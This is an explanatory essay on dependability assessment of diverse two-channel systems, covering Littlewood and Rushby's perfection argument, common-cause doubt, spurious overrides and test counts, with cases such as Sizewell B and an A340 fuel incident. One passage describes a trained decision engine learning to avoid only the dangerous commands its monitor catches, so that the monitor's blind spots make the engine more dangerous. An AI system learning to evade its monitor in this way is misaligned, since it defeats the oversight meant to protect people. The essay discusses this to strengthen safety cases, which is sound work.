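Some analysts assume that very simple parts do not fail from shared causes. Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026) make this assumption to keep their models manageable in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, which compares four designs for a self-driving highway system. They divide the failures of the complex computers into individual and common-cause shares, but assume that the simple, fully verifiable units fail only independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give a better reason why simplicity helps.

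The argument grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contains no faults, so it was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hardwired and far simpler, so one could plausibly claim, though not with certainty, that it has no design faults.

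Call the complex system A and the simple one B. "Perfect" means that B will never fail dangerously because of its design, however many demands it meets. The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. A joint failure therefore requires that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
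3. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished it, and is the same for every demand. Learning that B is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
4. The two probabilities can be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the third step with two urns. In the first, each ball is a demand the plant might face, and it is black if A would get that demand wrong. In the second, each ball is a program B's developers might have written, and it is black if that program is imperfect. Drawing from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

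The second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that defeats A, so the bound holds even if the same demands tend to defeat both channels. If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a one percent chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

The same argument applies to a decision engine and its monitor, with the engine's rate of dangerous commands in place of A's pfd. If the engine issues a dangerous command every ten years and the monitor has a one percent chance of being imperfect, design faults let one through at most once in a thousand years on average. Hardware failures add to this rate, because a seized valve won't close even if the monitor's program is perfect.

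However, the engine's failures must not depend on the monitor, and training can create such a dependence. If engineers train the engine with the monitor switched on and penalise every command the monitor stops, the engine may learn to avoid only the dangerous commands that the monitor catches. A blind spot in the monitor then makes the engine more dangerous too, so the two are no longer independent. Training the engine against a different check from the one used in service reduces this problem.

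### Justifying the second number

A one percent chance of imperfection is a degree of belief that the monitor contains at least one dangerous fault. It does not mean that the monitor misses one demand in a hundred. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for a very simple channel, but acknowledged that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

Ordinary programs fall far short of this. In the Knight-Leveson experiment, 78 percent of the students' programs failed at least one of the million tests, as did 44 percent of the AI-written programs in the later repetition. The chance that a program is imperfect may be even higher, because programs that passed every test could still contain faults.

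To justify one percent, the developers need a monitor small enough to analyse completely, a mathematical specification of what it must do, and a machine-checked proof that it meets that specification. They also have to account for everything the proof leaves out, such as the compiler, the sensors and the proof tool. Even a valid proof doesn't show that the specification is right, so Littlewood and Rushby want the monitor to check a safety property taken directly from the hazard analysis, such as "the vessel stays below 115 °C", instead of the engine's detailed software requirements.

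If a test of the finished monitor reveals a single dangerous failure, it disproves the claim of perfection, and fixing the fault does not justify keeping the old figure. The perfection argument doesn't work for an AI model that judges actions, since nobody could credibly claim that the model never makes a mistake.

### Doubts that go together

Multiplying the failure probabilities of layers A and B is valid when both are known, but an assessor has only uncertain estimates of them. If layer A fails unexpectedly in testing, the assessor may start to doubt that the engineers understood the process, and that doubt applies to layer B as well.

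Suppose the assessor is 99 percent sure that the requirements are right. If they are right, A's pfd is 0.0005 and B's chance of imperfection is 0.005. If they are wrong, the figures are 0.05 and 0.5. The weighted averages are about 0.001 and 0.01, and their product is 1 in 100,000. But the weighted average of the two products is about 25 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the one percent chance that the requirements are wrong.

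Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C for flaws that affect both channels, and assuming that any such flaw makes both fail every time. The limit becomes

P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × (pfd of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

If C is 1 in 100,000 and the other two numbers are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the result is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels until their product is 1 in 100 million only reduces the total to about 1 in 100,000, because the total can't be lower than C. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults, and Littlewood and Rushby base their value for C on that kind of limit.

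They consider this value cautious, but it is still a strong claim. Ariane 5's two units shared a specification that left out the rocket's new trajectory, and it's hard to see what evidence could have justified putting the chance of such an omission at one in 100,000. For a new type of decision engine, whose hazards people understand less well than a reactor's, C may need to be much larger.

Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that A's pfd is below 0.0001, and 90 percent sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 0.0001, can be at least 85 percent sure that the joint pfd is below one in a hundred million. The remaining 15 percent still affects the average joint pfd. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95 percent sure of a good value for each channel and says nothing about the other 5 percent. In the worst case, A's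 pfd and B's chance of imperfection are both 1 in that same 5 percent, and the average joint pfd is about 0.05. If the assessor can also rule out a pfd above 0.001 for A and a chance of imperfection above 0.1 for B, the worst-case average drops to about five in a million. A safety case therefore needs evidence that limits how bad each value could be, as well as evidence that each is probably good.

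### Adding spurious overrides to the estimate

The engine's reliability limits how often a monitor can miss something, because there is nothing to miss while the engine behaves. It does not limit spurious overrides. The monitor can cause those on its own, at any time, at an average rate of

(rate of spurious overrides if the monitor is imperfect) × (probability that it is imperfect)

A monitor can fail by missing a needed override or by overriding without cause. The total risk is the rate of each kind of failure multiplied by the harm it does, added together. For missed overrides, Littlewood and Rushby find a one-in-a-thousand chance of imperfection very useful. Imperfection of the second kind, meaning that the monitor is able to override without cause, needs separate evidence. Where a spurious override is itself dangerous, they suggest that the chance of this imperfection may have to be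 as low as one in a million, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely act falsely.

A program that works perfectly can still override at the wrong moment if its designers chose a poor indicator of danger. In 1997 an American Airlines A300 stalled several times. Its monitoring equipment was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible and therefore as a sign that a data link had failed. The roll was real, but the equipment reset the link as specified, which temporarily blanked the main cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. How well a reading indicates danger varies between events, so the estimate needs a separate failure rate for the indicator.

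Precautions against false alarms can make a safety layer miss real faults. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. The main fuel computer in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning system used its output only if both main computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning and should rarely cause a false one.

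### How much testing a claim needs

A channel that fails with probability p on each demand passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the channel's true failure probability is no higher than p, engineers need enough failure-free tests to bring (1 − p)ⁿ below 5 percent, which takes about 3/p tests. The last column assumes one test rig and ten minutes per test.

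| Claimed pfd | Failure-free tests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 3 weeks |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 7 months |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 6 years |
| 0.000001 | 3 million | 57 years |

If one test fails and the engineers don't change the program, they need about 4.7/p tests in total. If they do change it, the count restarts at zero.

Littlewood and Rushby consider testing practical for supporting claims of a probability of failure on demand (pfd) down to about 0.0001. More test rigs would shorten the testing time, but the tests must also resemble real demands, in the right proportions, and someone must be able to tell whether each response was correct. If one real demand in 10,000 is of a kind that the simulator never produces, no number of simulated tests can support a pfd below 0.0001. For the same reason, retraining a decision engine can undermine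 its monitor's test results even if the monitor hasn't changed, because the new version may create different demands from those in the tests.

Testing two channels separately to a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests each, but these tests don't show that the channels fail together only once in a million demands. Showing that directly would take three million tests of the pair.

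Some reliability requirements are far too strict to demonstrate by testing. In civil aircraft, each type of catastrophic failure must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft, which flies about ten million hours in its lifetime. If there are a hundred possible catastrophic failures, each must be rarer than one in a billion hours if none is to occur. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or 300 times the life of the fleet. The claim that an aircraft meets the requirement therefore has to rest mainly on design, analysis and experience with similar systems.

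Tests also cannot easily establish that a channel is perfect, because a program that fails once in ten million demands will look perfect in any realistic trial. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, that the channel is "quasi-perfect", meaning that it is unlikely to fail in its lifetime. If a reactor places two demands a year on its protection system for fifty years, a channel with a pfd of 0.0001 has a 99 percent chance of handling all 100. Tests support this claim better than a claim of perfection, but confidence still grows slowly. In one illustrative calculation, the threshold for quasi-perfection is a pfd of one in a million, and the assessor starts with 10 percent doubt that the channel meets it. A thousand failure-free tests guarantee a reduction in that doubt only to 4.7 percent, and 100,000 tests only to 2.5 percent.

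### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor can learn more from how the engineers reached the joint figure than from the figure itself. The safety case should include:

- A list of the causes of demands, with their frequencies and the layers that each cause disables.
- The source of every beta, the equipment it came from, and the result if it is three times as high.
- The exact property that the engineers proved about the monitor, the version they proved it for, and the parts of the path from sensor to valve that the proof does not cover.
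- All the test results, including failures and what the engineers changed afterwards, with an explanation of how they chose the test cases.
- The expected rate of spurious overrides per year, and the harm that one could do.
- The rate and types of demand that the current version of the engine creates, compared with those in the analysis.
- The events that would make the owners withdraw the claim, such as a dangerous failure of a monitor they had called perfect, or two layers failing on the same demand.

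If the estimated chance that all layers fail together is below one in 100,000, the assessor should also ask what reason there is to believe that a wrong requirement or an overlooked shared part is even less likely.
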